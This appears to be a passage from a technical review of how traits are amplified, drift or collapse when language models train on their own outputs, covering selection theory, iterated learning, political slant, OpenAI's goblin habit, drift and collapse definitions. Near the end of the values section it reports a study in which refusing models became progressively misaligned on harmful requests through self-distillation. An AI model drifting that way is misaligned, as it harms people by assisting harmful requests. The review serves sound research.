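The next model trains only on the picks and copies their distribution exactly, which gives the update rule

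$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{K\,w(x)}{w(x) + w(y_1) + \dots + w(y_{K-1})}\right]$$

where the average runs over the rival outputs $y_1, \dots, y_{K-1}$ from the same model. The factor after $p_t(x)$ is always less than $K$, so a choice among four images can at most quadruple an image's probability in one generation. As $K$ grows, the rule approaches $p_{t+1}(x) \propto p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}$. This is the preference-training formula with $\beta = 1$, and $t$ generations of it match a single round with $\beta = 1/t$. People who merely pick their favourite outputs can therefore have the same effect on a line of models as developers who run preference training.

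For a single habit and $K = 2$, the rule reduces exactly to the selection term in the one-habit equation. Suppose users pick the output with the habit 60% of the time when only one of the two shows it. The next share is then $x^2 + 2x(1-x) \times 0.6 = x + 0.2\,x(1-x)$, so $s = 0.2$. With the same mild preference and more outputs to choose from, the habit grows faster:

| Generation | Choice of 2 | Choice of 4 | Choice among very many |
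|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 11.8% | 12.9% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 22.1% | 32.5% | 45.8% |
| 10 | 42.6% | 68.7% | 86.5% |

Ferbach and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how fast the average reward rises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\text{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here $r_*$ is the highest reward of any output the first model can produce. The guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance of $e^r$. Each round removes some low-scoring outputs, so the variance eventually shrinks to zero and the growth stops.

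In the limit, the model produces only outputs with the top reward:

$$p_*(x) = \frac{p_0(x)}{P_0(r = r_*)} \quad \text{if } r(x) = r_*, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

These outputs keep the relative proportions they had in the first model. The loop can only produce outputs that the first model could already produce, but the output that eventually dominates may be one that the first model produced very rarely.

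The proof assumes unlimited samples, perfect copying and a reward that stays the same in every generation. The reward must have an upper limit, and the first model must have a nonzero probability of producing outputs that reach it. If its outputs only come arbitrarily close to the limit, the average reward still climbs towards it, but the distribution keeps narrowing and never settles. The constant reward is probably the least realistic assumption, since people can tire of a style once it is everywhere.

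To test the theory, Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as planes, cats and ships. In each of ten rounds, the model produced 50,000 images and a simulated chooser kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed a plane, the model ended up producing almost only planes.

They then changed the reward to the classifier's confidence in whichever class it assigned. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classes still became more and more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some than others. A score can thus amplify a trait that nobody meant to reward, as long as the trait correlates with a high score.

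Real data limits the effect. If each training set has $\lambda$ parts of chosen synthetic data to one part of real data, and $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$, the model's distance from the real data never exceeds

$$\text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{\text{real}}) \le -\log\big(1 - \lambda(K-1)\big)$$

When each output is chosen from four candidates, this guarantee applies only if chosen outputs make up less than a quarter of the data. The average reward still ends up higher than in the real data, so the real examples weaken the effect of selection but don't cancel it. In a CIFAR-10 run where a third of the data was synthetic, the classes stayed roughly equal in size and the reward rose before levelling off. The theorem doesn't cover that mix when outputs are chosen from three or more candidates, so its condition is probably stricter than necessary.

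### The learner's own bias

Linguists and psychologists have studied a similar process in people, called iterated learning. One person learns a language from examples, then produces examples for the next person, and so on. Features such as regular grammar may become universal simply because they are easier to learn.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyse chains of learners who follow Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior $P(h)$, a probability for every hypothesis $h$ about what the language is. After seeing data $d$, the learner updates this to

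$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

The prior covers everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, including limited memory and quirks of the learning procedure, not just opinions.

Suppose each learner samples a hypothesis according to these updated probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish prove that the chance of a learner holding hypothesis $h$ then converges to the prior $P(h)$, whatever language the chain started with. The core of the proof is short. If one learner's hypothesis already follows the prior, the data that learner produces follows $P(d)$, and the next learner's hypothesis has the distribution

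$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid h)\,P(h) = P(h)$$

The prior thus reproduces itself. If the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other, the prior is the only distribution that does this, and the chain must approach it. The first learner's data enters only once, while the prior influences every generation. More data per generation slows the approach but does not change the final distribution.

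The outcome can be very different if learners take the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling one. Imagine two languages, A and B, and learners whose prior gives A a probability of 60%. Each example points to the right language 90% of the time. The share of learners who speak A in the long run is as follows:

| How learners choose | Prior for A | Examples per learner | Long-run share of A |
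|---|---|---|---|
| Sample a hypothesis | 60% | 1 or 2 | 60% |
| Take the best hypothesis | 60% | 1 | 50% |
| Take the best hypothesis | 60% | 2 | 95% |
| Take the best hypothesis | 95% | 1 | 100% |

A single example outweighs a 60% prior, so a learner who picks the most probable hypothesis always follows the example, and the prior has no effect. With two examples, the evidence conflicts 18% of the time, and the learner settles every conflict in favour of A. A speaker of B is therefore followed by a speaker of A 19% of the time. A speaker of A is followed by a speaker of B only when both examples are misleading, which happens 1% of the time. The long-run share of A is $0.19/(0.19+0.01) = 95\%$. A prior of 51% would give the same result, so a very slight bias can make A nearly universal.

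Learners who sample avoid this because they settle only some of the conflicts in favour of A, so the less likely language keeps a share proportional to its prior. Griffiths and Kalish show that chains of learners who take the best hypothesis behave like a variant of expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between filling in missing data and refitting. The end point of such a chain depends on the amount and accuracy of the data as well as on the prior.

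Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply this theory to language models and reach a stronger conclusion. They assume that all generations share one prior, that each learner picks the most probable hypothesis, and that any filter simply accepts or rejects each hypothesis. They argue that after enough generations, every learner puts all its probability on a single hypothesis $h^*$, a peak of the prior among the hypotheses that pass the filter, so even an alternative that was only slightly less probable at the start disappears.

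The strong result seems to need idealised conditions, so the direction of change it predicts is more reliable than the end point. The proof treats the chain as expectation-maximisation and makes little allowance for the noise of small samples. In the two-language example, that noise keeps 5% of learners on B when each sees two examples, and removes A's advantage entirely when each sees one.

Ren and colleagues tested the direction of amplification with models that learned from examples in their prompts, with no change to their weights. The models invented acronyms and were biased towards common words. In a chain that began with four common-word acronyms among 20 examples, the share of common words ended at about 94%. When the researchers passed only uncommon-word acronyms to the next round, the share ended between 22% and 50%, depending on the starting mix.

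They found the same pattern in repeated preference training of Llama 2 7B, where another language model ranked the answers by helpfulness. Answers grew longer as training went on and ended up much longer than with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. Asking the ranking model to favour concise answers slowed this growth without making the answers less helpful, but demanding brevity very strongly did make them less helpful.

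It isn't clear which kind of learner a language model is. Training produces one set of weights that fits the data well, which resembles taking the best hypothesis. But those weights can represent a 60/40 split between two answers, and sampling then reproduces the split. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) treats a model's built-in learning tendencies as its prior, including preferences for frequent forms, simple patterns and text that is coherent from one word to the next. Each generation in that study learned from 50,000 passages, far more than people see in laboratory chains. This larger amount of data should slow the amplification but not eliminate it.

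The theory also assumes that the prior never changes. That assumption fits a reset loop better than a continued one, in which the prior changes as the chain proceeds.

### When feedback stays limited

Sampling and taking the most likely option also have different effects when a model produces training data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of women who could be either doctors or nurses, in a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. A classifier that always gives the most likely label calls all of them nurses, which makes the next dataset more skewed. A model that samples its labels calls two-thirds of them nurses, which leaves the proportion unchanged.

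In their loop, each round adds $m$ new examples with human labels and $k$ with the current model's labels, and developers keep all earlier data. Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias of the model's outputs differs from that of its training data by at most $\delta$ on average. This has to hold for any labels that the data might acquire, and $\delta$ must not increase as the dataset grows. Under these conditions, the model's bias never departs from that of the original human data by more than

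$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

The bound follows from a balance argument. Let $D$ be the excess bias in the training data once it has settled. The model's excess bias is then at most $D + \delta$. New human data has no excess bias, so the mixture satisfies $D = \frac{k}{m+k}(D + \delta)$, which gives $D = k\delta/m$. Adding $\delta$ gives the bound. The bias can reach twice the error of one generation if half of the new labels are human, and five times that error if a fifth are human. With no human labels, the bias has no limit.

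Three experiments show how strongly amplification depends on $\delta$. Taori and Hashimoto first trained a classifier on images, half of which showed dogs, and from the start it predicted dogs in close to the right proportion. The share of dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points over the run when the model supplied 80% of new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied 50%.

The next task was to label who was doing what in a photograph. In activities where 70% of the people were women, the first model predicted women 90% of the time. This 20-point error makes the bound useless, because even twice the error, added to 70%, exceeds 100%. After 16 rounds, the model predicted women 97% of the time when models supplied 80% of the labels, and 95% of the time when they supplied half. The loop also made the model more likely to predict men in activities where men were the majority.

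The third experiment used GPT-2 to complete sentences and restarted from the original weights each round. One version sampled from the likely tokens, and the other used beam search, which looks for the most probable text. The average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive output, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam-search result exceeded the estimated bound. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to beam search not being guaranteed to be calibrated.

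Amplification can also push a rate down. In the same experiment, 23% of the original sentences were toxic, but only 14.5% of the first model's were. With beam search, the rate fell to 11.5%, further from the human data, while with sampling it stayed at 14.5%.

Training for five times as many passes, until the model nearly memorised its data, made beam search behave more like sampling. The final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, but the model became far worse at predicting new text, with its perplexity rising from 32 to 599.

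### Political slant in GPT-2

*Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether political slant grows in a loop. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then generated a new version of each article by continuing its title and successive 64-token blocks of its text. The next generation trained on these versions. A separate classifier rated the slant of the generated articles.

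The first fine-tuned model wrote right-leaning articles 53.7% of the time, even though its training data was balanced. The share rose to 67.6% by the sixth generation and then levelled off. Centrist articles stayed at around 35%, so right-leaning articles replaced left-leaning ones. In one example, every model from the first onwards turned an article about "undocumented immigrants" into one about "illegal immigrants".

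The model always generated text without random sampling. According to Taori and Hashimoto's argument, this makes amplification more likely, so a loop with ordinary sampling might show less of it. The text also became largely incoherent by the tenth generation, which makes the classifier's later labels hard to interpret.

The study is best known for its claim that slant grows even when collapse is under control. Wang and colleagues tried three remedies: training for many more passes, keeping 10% of the real articles in every round, and keeping all earlier datasets. The extra passes delayed the growth in slant but made the text worse. The other two remedies prevented collapse. After ten generations, 41.9% of articles were right-leaning when real articles were kept and 42.7% when earlier datasets were kept, both below the starting level. These figures contradict *Bias Amplification*, a summary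 by Holistic AI, where several of the researchers work. It states that none of the three remedies stopped the bias from growing.

The claim rests instead on another run, in which the researchers used only centrist articles and kept 10% of them in every round. The text stayed coherent while the share of centrist output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. But because the real articles were all centrist, $h$ in the one-habit equation was close to 100%, and the pull of outside information would have raised the share even without amplification by the loop. The run shows that slant can change without collapse, but not that the loop pushed it beyond the human data.

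The general claim has better support in theory. The published version of the paper reports simulations in which bias grows without any sampling error, as Wang and colleagues explain. Ferbach and colleagues' selection rule also works with unlimited samples.

Wang and colleagues also looked for separate causes inside GPT-2. Of the 9,216 neurons they examined, 3,243 had weight changes that went along with changes in slant, and 1,033 had weight changes that went along with changes in text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons. Unrelated groups of these sizes would share about 364 by chance, which suggests that the two sets of changes are largely independent. This doesn't show that either group of neurons causes the changes in slant or quality.

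### Surface markers and deeper syntax

Several habits can grow or shrink at once, and their directions may have something in common. In the experiment that found more connecting words and fewer passives, Liu sorted 17 features of English by depth, meaning the number of nested grammatical relations that each one needs. An adverb such as "however" needs none, because a writer can insert it almost anywhere. The averages for GPT-2 fell steadily with depth:

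| Depth | Examples | Average change after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Connecting words, hedges such as "perhaps", em dashes | +24.9% |
| 1 | Regular past tense, sentences that open with "And" or "But" | -10.0% |
| 2 | Questions, passives, relative clauses | -47.2% |
| 3 | Subjunctives | -52.7% |

Common measures of complexity rose instead. The average word grew from 4.9 to 6.2 characters, and sentence-structure diagrams became 45% deeper. Someone who checked only these measures would conclude that the writing had become richer, even though questions had fallen by 92%. Liu attributes this to the model chaining phrases together instead of nesting clauses.

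The pattern is a tendency with many exceptions. Exclamation marks, which have a depth of zero, almost vanished. In one of the other four models, parentheses became about eight times as common and questions increased. Across all five models, depth explains about 29% of the variation in how the features rank by rate of change, more than their initial frequency does. This counts against the view that rare features always disappear first. However, every prompt was the opening of a statement, which probably contributed to the loss of questions.

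The rise of surface markers also depended on how Liu sampled the text. With exact sampling, even the group with a depth of zero shrank. When Liu sampled closer to the most likely tokens, nearly every feature declined. Deeper syntax declined in both variants, but connecting words and hedges no longer increased. Self-training alone therefore doesn't explain their increase in the main run. That run's penalty on repeated tokens is one possible cause.

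### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the clearest public case of amplification in a commercial line of models, in which the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in metaphors. OpenAI first measured this in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation. Since that model's launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which the company did not find alarming at the time.

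The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that the words were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered, whose instructions called for playful language. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so its responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

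The instructions accounted for part of this, and the training reward for more. OpenAI compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This is selection in the sense of Ferbach and colleagues. The words tended to appear in answers that scored well for playfulness, so they were rewarded even though nobody intended it.

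The reward applied only to responses given under the Nerdy personality instructions. But as the words became more common under those instructions during training, they also became more common without the instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one setting to the other. This could happen within one training run, before any output reaches a later model, because both settings use the same weights.

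OpenAI also describes a loop that could carry the habit further:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers contain creature words.
3. The model uses these words more often in the answers it produces during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as fine-tuning examples.
5. The next round of training makes the words more likely still.

OpenAI's search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 gives direct evidence that outputs were reused. It found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI also found that using the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become a similar habit, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

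OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and use of the words under GPT-5.4 dropped. It also removed the training reward that favoured the words and filtered out training examples that contained them. These training changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction against using them to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool.

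The account gives strong evidence that a reward favoured the habit and that the habit spread beyond the setting where the reward applied. It also shows that model-written examples of the habit reached a later model's training data, but not how much those examples mattered. GPT-5.5 may have learned the words from them, from a reward that was still in use, or from both. OpenAI reports only relative increases for GPT-5.1, so the size of the original habit is unknown.

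To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have to compare a model trained with both the reward and the creature examples to otherwise identical models that each lacked one of them. It has published no such comparison. Its fix removed both at once, so if later models mentioned goblins less often, we couldn't tell which of the two had done more to spread them.

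## Drift: change without a direction

A habit can spread through a line of models even if nothing favours it, because each generation copies the sampling errors of the last. Genes pass between generations with the same kind of sampling error, and population geneticists have a standard model of this process.

### The Wright-Fisher process

In the Wright-Fisher process, a population has a fixed size, and each member of the next generation copies the gene of a randomly chosen member of the current one. If 10% of the current generation carries a certain gene variant, each copy has a 10% chance of being that variant, so the expected share in the next generation is also 10%. The actual share will usually be slightly higher or lower, and that new share, rather than the original 10%, becomes the expected share for the following generation.

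Riis applies this process to a corpus, a body of public text that models both learn from and add to. The first theorem starts with the simplest possible language model, which draws each word independently of the words around it. Let $\mu_t$ be the share of the corpus at generation $t$ that belongs to some chosen group of words. In each generation the model writes $M$ new words, which replace a fraction $\alpha$ of the corpus, and $K_t$ of the new words belong to the group. Then

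$$\mu_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\mu_t + \alpha\,\frac{K_t}{M}, \qquad K_t \sim \text{Bin}(M, \mu_t)$$

The first term is the text that stays and the second is the new text. $\text{Bin}(M, \mu_t)$ is the binomial distribution, which gives the number of successes in $M$ independent draws that each succeed with probability $\mu_t$. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_{t+1} \mid \mu_t] = \mu_t, \qquad \text{Var}(\mu_{t+1} \mid \mu_t) = \frac{\alpha^2 \mu_t(1-\mu_t)}{M}$$

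The first equation means that the expected share never changes, so the process has no direction. The second gives the variance of each random move. When $\alpha = 1$, the new words replace the whole corpus, and the process is exactly Wright-Fisher.

In this version, the text that stays contains the word group in exactly the old proportion. Riis's appendix analyses a noisier version, in which $M$ is the size of the whole corpus and the model overwrites $\alpha M$ randomly chosen positions. Chance then also affects which old words survive, and the variance is approximately $\alpha(2-\alpha)\,\mu_t(1-\mu_t)/M$. The two versions agree at $\alpha = 1$ but not below it. With $M = 1{,}000$, a word-group share of 10% and half the corpus replaced, the typical move is 0.47 percentage points in the first version and 0.82 in the second, compared with 0.95 under full replacement. The second version better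 describes a corpus of fixed size in which new text displaces old text at random.

Keeping some of the old text slows drift but doesn't change the probability of each final outcome. Riis proves for the second version that, for any $\alpha$ above zero, a word group filling $k$ of the $M$ positions eventually fills the whole corpus with probability $k/M$ and otherwise disappears for good.

### Ten per cent after 25 generations

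In the earlier example of a habit that starts at 10%, with 1,000 outputs per generation, each random move is typically about 0.95 percentage points. Because the moves are as likely to cancel as to reinforce each other, 25 of them add up to about $\sqrt{25} = 5$ times one move, or 4.7 points. The average across many chains is still 10%, but most chains are now between 5% and 15%.

An exact formula follows from the fraction $1/n$ of its variety that a chain loses, on average, in each generation of $n$ outputs. The average share stays at its starting value $x_0$, so whatever variety the chains lose internally reappears as variance between them:

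$$\text{Var}(x_t) = x_0(1-x_0)\left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)^t\right]$$

The sample size makes a great difference to the result:

| Outputs sampled per generation | Typical distance from 10% after 25 generations |
|---|---|
| 100 | 14.1 points |
| 1,000 | 4.7 points |
| 100,000 | 0.47 points |
| 10 million | 0.05 points |

If sampling were the only source of noise, a company that trains on millions of outputs could ignore drift in common habits, but rare habits would still drift. A habit that appears in one output in a million occurs ten times on average in 10 million outputs, but the count in a single generation is typically off by about three, or roughly a third.

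### More noise than the formula predicts

The formula assumes that outputs are independent, but in real loops they often aren't. The shared random seeds in *Break Step* are an extreme case. In a simplified model of one word at one position, sharing a seed across a batch of 2,100 texts makes the variance of a rare word's share about a thousand times what it would be with independent draws, so for that word the batch is as noisy as about two independent texts.

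The experiment tested every combination of two conditions: whether all texts in a batch shared a seed, and whether the seed returned in every generation. The table shows the number of distinct four-word phrases divided by the total number after three generations, for two versions of StableLM, a small public model. This ratio began at 0.98 or above in every chain.

| Seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
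|---|---|---|
| Shared by the batch, same every generation | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Shared by the batch, new every generation | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| Separate for each text, same every generation | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Separate for each text, new every generation | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Only the first combination, in which noise acts as selection, caused a rapid loss of variety. The second produced something closer to true drift, with very large random changes. In StableLM-3B, one phrase first appeared in the fourth generation and reached 15% of texts by the eighth. In another model, a phrase jumped to 30% in a single generation.

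This problem may have affected published work. *Break Step* examined the released data from an earlier study of collapse, which had fine-tuned the much larger Gemma-2-27B. In one round, three-quarters of the training rows were texts that each occurred 54 to 60 times, about the number of repeats that a shared seed would produce with that study's code.

The choice of prompts, the order of the training examples and the hardware add further noise. Rerunning a chain with the same seed changed its phrase score by up to 0.017, and moving to another computing cluster changed it by up to 0.07. The spread between real chains should therefore usually be wider than the formula predicts from the number of outputs alone.

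### Bias from sampling and fitting

Extra noise would leave the average unchanged, but real training also moves it. When every text had its own seed, five of the eight models in *Break Step* still changed slowly, and the other three became incoherent. The five models' text became harder for an outside model to predict, and its perplexity rose by between a third and about 100% in three generations. *Break Step* calls this slow change drift, but perplexity rose in all five models, which suggests that the change has a direction.

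*Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Han, 2026) measures how much of such a change comes from sampling and how much from fitting. Diffusion language models start with blank positions and fill in several at once. If a model gives equal probability to "New York" and "Los Angeles" and fills in both words in one step, it can produce "New Angeles", because it chooses each word independently. Its outputs therefore differ systematically from what it has learned, even with unlimited samples.

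Han had two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, answer school maths problems and train on their own answers for four rounds. The marker that ends an answer moved steadily earlier, from an average position of 199 to 47 in LLaDA and from 170 to 53 in Dream, although text often continued after it. To separate the causes, Han also sampled each newly trained model one token at a time, which avoids the parallel-sampling error. Fitting accounts for the difference between the training data and these samples, and the sampler accounts for the difference between these samples and the model's usual parallel outputs. In the first round, fitting and the sampler moved the marker about equally far.

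Ordinary language models write one token at a time and so avoid this sampling error, but they still have to fit their data, which can add bias. In a long chain, even a small bias can outgrow the noise. The evidence on how much bias fitting adds is mixed. In the trivia experiment by Sumit and colleagues, entropy stayed flat with exact sampling and a single pass over the data, as expected of a neutral process over a few rounds. In Liu's experiment, questions and passives declined even with exact sampling.

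### What self-training changed inside two models

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* compared a self-trained chain with its human-text control over five generations for each of two models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Each generation trained on about 5 million tokens, and sampling had no cut-offs.

By the fifth generation, the self-trained Pythia's perplexity on unseen human text was 2.13 times that of its control, and Gemma's was 1.46 times that of its control. Self-training caused these gaps. Gemma's control improved over the same period, but the perplexity of Pythia's control rose from 23 to about 30, so comparing the self-trained Pythia with its starting model would have overstated the effect of self-training.

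The researchers then examined the models' internal activity with sparse autoencoders, which describe it as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features match recognisable concepts. They built the dictionaries from the starting models and applied them to every later generation. In Pythia, the dictionary described the self-trained line less and less well compared with the control. In Gemma, the gap was small in an early layer and large in a late one.

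Adapting the dictionary to each generation closed most of the gap in both models, so self-training had shifted the internal activity without making it much harder to describe. One change remained in Pythia. Information such as a person's profession or the sentiment of a review was still present but spread over more features, so the few most useful features predicted it less well than in the control. Gemma showed no consistent change of this kind.

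The control shows that self-training caused these differences. It doesn't show whether they had a direction, because each line used a single training seed. The measures would not reveal a direction either, because a dictionary built for the starting model fits worse when the model changes in almost any direction. A growing gap could therefore come from either drift or selection.

### Drift in values and manner

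A model's values or manner could drift just as its vocabulary can, but no experiment so far seems to have shown this in the narrow sense. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) tracked political lean over 20 generations, using five random seeds. The study fine-tuned small models on tweets by US senators, in five mixes from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing. Each generation started from a fresh base model and learned from a growing pool of human and model-written tweets. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, rated the lean of the models' output.

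The average moved in a direction that depended on the human data. Strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing chains became more moderate, moderately left-wing ones moved further left, and moderately right-wing ones crossed to the left. These shifts would fit a pull towards a point somewhat left of centre. Neutral tweets became more common and extreme ones rarer. Bias in the judge could put the centre in the wrong place, but it wouldn't by itself make the ratings change over the generations. The change therefore had a direction, but not the rightward one seen in the earlier GPT-2 experiment, so neither result can be assumed to hold for language models in general.

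When Roe and colleagues reran a chain in which superstitious optimism had risen sharply, the rise never recurred. These reruns come closest to showing drift in manner. But one large rise failing to recur doesn't establish that the average stayed the same, and they reran few of their chains this way.

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Goal Drift Index" that combines changes in meaning, vocabulary, format and the overall distribution of outputs. The paper applies it to Qwen3-8B over up to 20 cycles of self-improvement on 189 tasks. The index rose at first and levelled off after three to five cycles. It measures how far outputs have moved, so it can't distinguish drift from selection, and a change of format can raise it even if the model's goals stay the same. The cycles also appear to revise answers without retraining the model. The convergence figures should be treated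 with caution because the paper gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

The clearest change in values had a direction. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) started with models that refused harmful requests and repeatedly trained them to match the predictions they would have made with an extra, harmless cue in the prompt. Although the models learned only from their own safe outputs, they became steadily more misaligned on a wide range of harmful requests.

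### Selection mistaken for drift

Apparent drift may often be unnoticed selection. In Liu and Han's experiment, for example, the sampling settings caused common words such as "the" and "of" to decline. The sampler penalised any token that had already appeared in a text, and penalised it more each time it recurred. Common words recur most, so every generation learned from text with too few of them. When Liu and Han removed the penalties, the starting models used 302 of these words per thousand instead of 211, and the rate rose in each of the next four generations.

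Running repeated chains can reveal this kind of selection even if nobody knows its source. In the 25-generation example with 1,000 outputs, the average of 20 chains is uncertain by about 1.05 percentage points. Selection as weak as $s = 0.01$ would raise that average from 10% to about 12.5%, an increase of more than twice the uncertainty.

The test is reliable only if the experimenter chooses the habit in advance. Among thousands of phrases that drift at random, some will become much more common, and the most common phrase at the end will almost always have grown. Anyone who picks that phrase afterwards will mistake drift for amplification. The experimenter can run new chains to check whether the same phrase rises again.

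Selection can also leave the average unchanged, as when it favours whichever option is already ahead. In the earlier temperature example, if a model starts evenly split between two answers and developers sample at 0.8, half the chains move towards each answer. With 1,000 outputs per generation, the chains would typically be about 17 points from their starting level after ten generations, compared with 5 points under pure drift. Experimenters should therefore check the average and also compare the spread between chains with the Wright-Fisher prediction. A wider spread than predicted could also mean that the outputs were not independent, but repeating the experiment at a temperature of 1 would help to distinguish this from selection.

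## Collapse: the loss of variety and accuracy

If drift continues without outside information, a chain eventually loses all its variety. With large samples this would take hundreds of generations or more, yet several experiments have produced repetitive or meaningless text within ten. Researchers call most of these failures "model collapse", but they don't all mean the same thing by it.

### Eight definitions of collapse

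Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, went through 28 papers and found eight definitions, some of which the papers used without stating them. They illustrate the confusion with a chain of very simple statistical models. Each generation fits a linear formula to data, generates new noisy data from that formula and discards the old data. This chain has collapsed under four of the definitions but not under the other four:

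| Collapse means that | Does the simple chain collapse? |
|---|---|
| Average error on real data rises catastrophically | Yes |
| Average error rises at all, compared with training on real data | Yes |
| Average error grows without limit over the generations | Yes |
| The variety of outputs shrinks towards zero | No |
| Extra training data no longer helps as much as real data would | Yes |
| Whole types of content disappear or blend together | No |
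| Rare content disappears | No |
| Models produce content unlike anything in the real data | No |

Each refit adds a new error to the old ones, so on average the formula moves further from the truth. The data remain varied because the noise in them stays the same size.

In an image experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, but another team disputed the label because the error had stopped rising.

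### Early collapse, late collapse and mode collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., *Nature*, 2024) gives the best-known definition of collapse, which has two stages. In early collapse, a model begins to lose the rare content of the original data. It may still handle ordinary requests well while failing on a minority dialect or an unusual disease. In late collapse, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often have much less variety, and by the end the model is useless for almost everything.

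Mode collapse is an older term for a failure within a single training run. A "mode" here is a cluster of similar examples, such as pictures of one kind of animal. An image generator trained entirely on real pictures of ten animals can still learn to produce only three of them. If something common in the real training data is already missing from the first generation's outputs, that training run caused the loss, but if it disappears only in a later generation, the loop caused it. Some researchers also use "mode collapse" for the loss of whole types of content over a loop, which is one of the eight definitions.

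Xie and Hu distinguish model collapse from two other ways training can damage a model. Catastrophic forgetting happens when training on a new task overwrites what a model learned from an earlier one. Data poisoning happens when an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data.

### What sampling noise can do in ten generations

Suppose one text in 1,000 contains a particular regional word, and developers sample 1,000 texts to train the next model. The chance that none of them contains the word is

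$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

In the neutral Wright-Fisher model, the word can then never return. If the word survives, it faces a similar risk in the next round. The chance of losing it depends strongly on how often it appears at the start:

| Expected appearances in the first 1,000 texts | Lost after one generation | Lost after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
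| 10 | Less than 0.01% | About 18% |
| 100 | Practically never | Practically never |

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove more generally that the time a chain takes to lose a word grows roughly in proportion to the number of times the word occurred in the original text.

Overall variety falls far more slowly. If each generation loses an average of $1/n$ of its variety, a chain with $n = 1{,}000$ sampled outputs per generation has 99% of its variety after ten generations and takes about 693 generations to lose half of it. Sampling noise can therefore cause early collapse within a few generations while a measure of overall variety barely changes. For noise alone to halve the variety in ten generations, each generation would have to learn from only about 15 independent outputs.

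However, the right value of $n$ can be smaller than the size of the dataset. If developers sample one answer per question and the model learns each question separately, $n$ is 1, and the answers lose all variety at once. Real models generalise across questions, which averages out much of the noise and probably explains why entropy could stay flat in the trivia experiment by Sumit and colleagues.

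A bias against a form in every generation removes it much faster than noise does. If each model fits its data imperfectly and reproduces a rare word only 80% as often as the last one did, the word is almost 90% less common after ten generations. A filter that keeps texts with the word half as often as other texts would reduce them from one text in 1,000 to about one in a million in ten generations. Top-p sampling can remove the word in a single generation if it is never among the most likely tokens. When a chain with a large dataset loses most of its variety within ten generations, the likely causes are imperfect fitting, narrowed sampling or filtering.

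### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to three kinds of error that build up over the generations:

- **Statistical approximation error** comes from finite samples. It is the noise in the calculation above, and it disappears as the sample grows.
- **Functional expressivity error** arises when a model is too simple to represent its data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two separate peaks. If this were the only error, it would occur only in the first generation, because later models could copy the single curve exactly.
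- **Functional approximation error** comes from the training procedure, which may fail to find the best weights even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

A more powerful model doesn't necessarily help. It can represent the original data better, but it can also copy the noise in its sample more closely.

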